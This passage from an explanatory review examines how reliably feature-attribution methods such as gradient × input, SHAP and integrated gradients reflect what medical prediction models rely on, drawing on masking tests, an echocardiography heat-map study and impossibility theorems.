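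These low values mean that the method with the best average score isn't guaranteed to be the best for an individual case, which is the guarantee a clinician would want. The averages can still be accurate, since 10,000 images are enough to measure an average precisely. The best method may also differ from one image to another.

For gradient × input, the damage from masking the top pixels first had a correlation of 0.53 with the damage from masking the bottom pixels first. This means the two measures disagree, although the number could be mistaken for moderate agreement. Good scores should produce large damage in the first test and small damage in the second. Some images are probably fragile, so the prediction drops whichever pixels are masked. Subtracting each image's random-masking result before computing the correlation would remove much of this effect.

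*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that how methods rank in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the value used to replace masked features. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of the consistency checks to newer measures and notes that a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

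### Reliance, cause and clinical meaning

Suppose a risk model gives a high weight to a code for renewing a prescription. Masking the code lowers the AUC, so the relevance scores correctly indicate that the model relies on it. But the code may only be a sign that a patient sees a doctor often, in which case renewing fewer prescriptions wouldn't lower anyone's risk of death.

The laboratory study has an example of the reverse, a cause that the model doesn't rely on. A shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, makes bacterial infections more likely, yet masking the neutrophil count had no measurable effect on predicting them. Masking kidney filtration, albumin and haemoglobin had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that a two-year prediction depends more on general decline than on a brief drop in neutrophils. A reader who took the masking results as a list of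 causes would wrongly leave out neutrophil shortage.

A model can also rely on an input because that input identifies a type of patient. In the same study, codes for cancer that had spread to the lungs or digestive organs appeared in 27.5% of the ovarian cancer data and 1.2% of the myeloma data. The AUC for predicting metastatic disease was 0.73 over all patients, but only 0.64 within ovarian cancer and 0.61 within myeloma. Part of the model's performance therefore seems to come from telling the two cancers apart. Masking a blood test could lower the overall AUC by hiding which cancer the patient has, even if the test doesn't help predict whether the cancer will spread. Repeating the masking within each cancer would separate these effects.

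Even faithful relevance scores can't show whether lowering a risk factor would help patients, because masking only changes their records. Researchers need a trial or a careful causal analysis of patient data to find that out.

### The heart region that one model barely used

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether heat maps that highlight the right anatomy show that a model uses it. The study used a transformer and a convolutional network that estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound videos of the heart. The heat maps came from the Chefer method and Grad-CAM, not gradient × input.

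Researchers usually judge such maps by how much of the highlighted area falls inside an expert's outline of the ventricle. Han and Kim compared this overlap with the overlap for random maps, then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. As a control, they replaced an area of the same size outside the ventricle.

| | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
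| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control area | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Scans where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% |

Judged by their heat maps, the networks look similar. But the convolutional network depends on the ventricle far more. Overlap was also useless for finding the individual scans in which the transformer relied on the ventricle, with an AUC of 0.52, and only modestly useful for the convolutional network, at 0.67. (The transformer's overlap in its three training runs averages 0.497, which is only 3.0 times the stated chance level of 0.164, so the gap in overlap may be larger than it looks.)

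The conclusion depended on which video frames Han and Kim altered. Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only those two, the transformer's estimate moved no more than with the control area. When they replaced the ventricle in every frame, the estimate moved twice as much. In the first test, the other 30 frames had supplied the missing information, as neighbouring hourly readings do in an intensive-care record.

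The replacement may exaggerate the networks' dependence on the ventricle. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the new pixels came from brighter tissue outside the ventricle, so the replacement probably changed the ventricle's brightness more than the control area's. This affects both networks, so it matters less when comparing them. Han and Kim also point out that a network could get equivalent information from the surrounding heart muscle, in which case replacing the ventricle would understate how much the network uses the heart's motion.

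### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular relevance scores can be no better than guessing for certain questions. The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of reference inputs $\mu$:

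$$\sum_j R_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score for input $j$ depends only on $f_j$. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The question is how the model behaves near one patient, for example whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if sodium rose slightly. Someone looks at the score for sodium and chooses between two possible answers. Sensitivity and specificity are their chances of being right under each answer, for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

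$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the scores offer no guaranteed improvement on it.

The proof changes the model far from the patient. In an example with one input, the reference value is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5, then stays flat. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 over the same range, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 1 at the patient's value. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both models, because each model's output is 1 higher for the patient than at the reference. Yet a small increase from the patient's value leaves model A's output unchanged and lowers model B's.

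Gradient × input distinguishes A from B, scoring them 0 and −2. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the method is linear but not complete. For example, its scores for $f = x_1 x_2$ add up to twice the output. The method is complete on ReLU networks without intercepts, but those networks are too restricted to meet the theorem's assumption that the model can take almost any shape away from the patient.

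Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient gives a reliable answer to the question for small enough changes. Gradient × input contains the same information unless the input is zero, in which case the score is zero for every model. A standardised input is zero for any patient whose value is average.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradient × input, but that doesn't make the method better at predicting the effect of masking, which is usually a large change to the input. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 1 in both models, exactly as integrated gradients predicts. Gradient × input predicts no change for A and a rise of 2 for B. Whether the theorem applies to a method therefore doesn't determine how well the method does on the masking test.

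The theorem also concerns the worst case. It doesn't apply to linear models, and a trained network may be much better behaved than the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and moved individual inputs up and down to measure how the predictions changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments didn't include gradient × input.

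Their practical advice is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the input in question. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and the aim is to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the input moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, the chance of detecting it with $n$ random values is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n$$

which is 92% for five values. The number grows quickly when inputs have to change together, to roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs. For one patient's sodium, though, a handful of runs can answer the question without any relevance scores.
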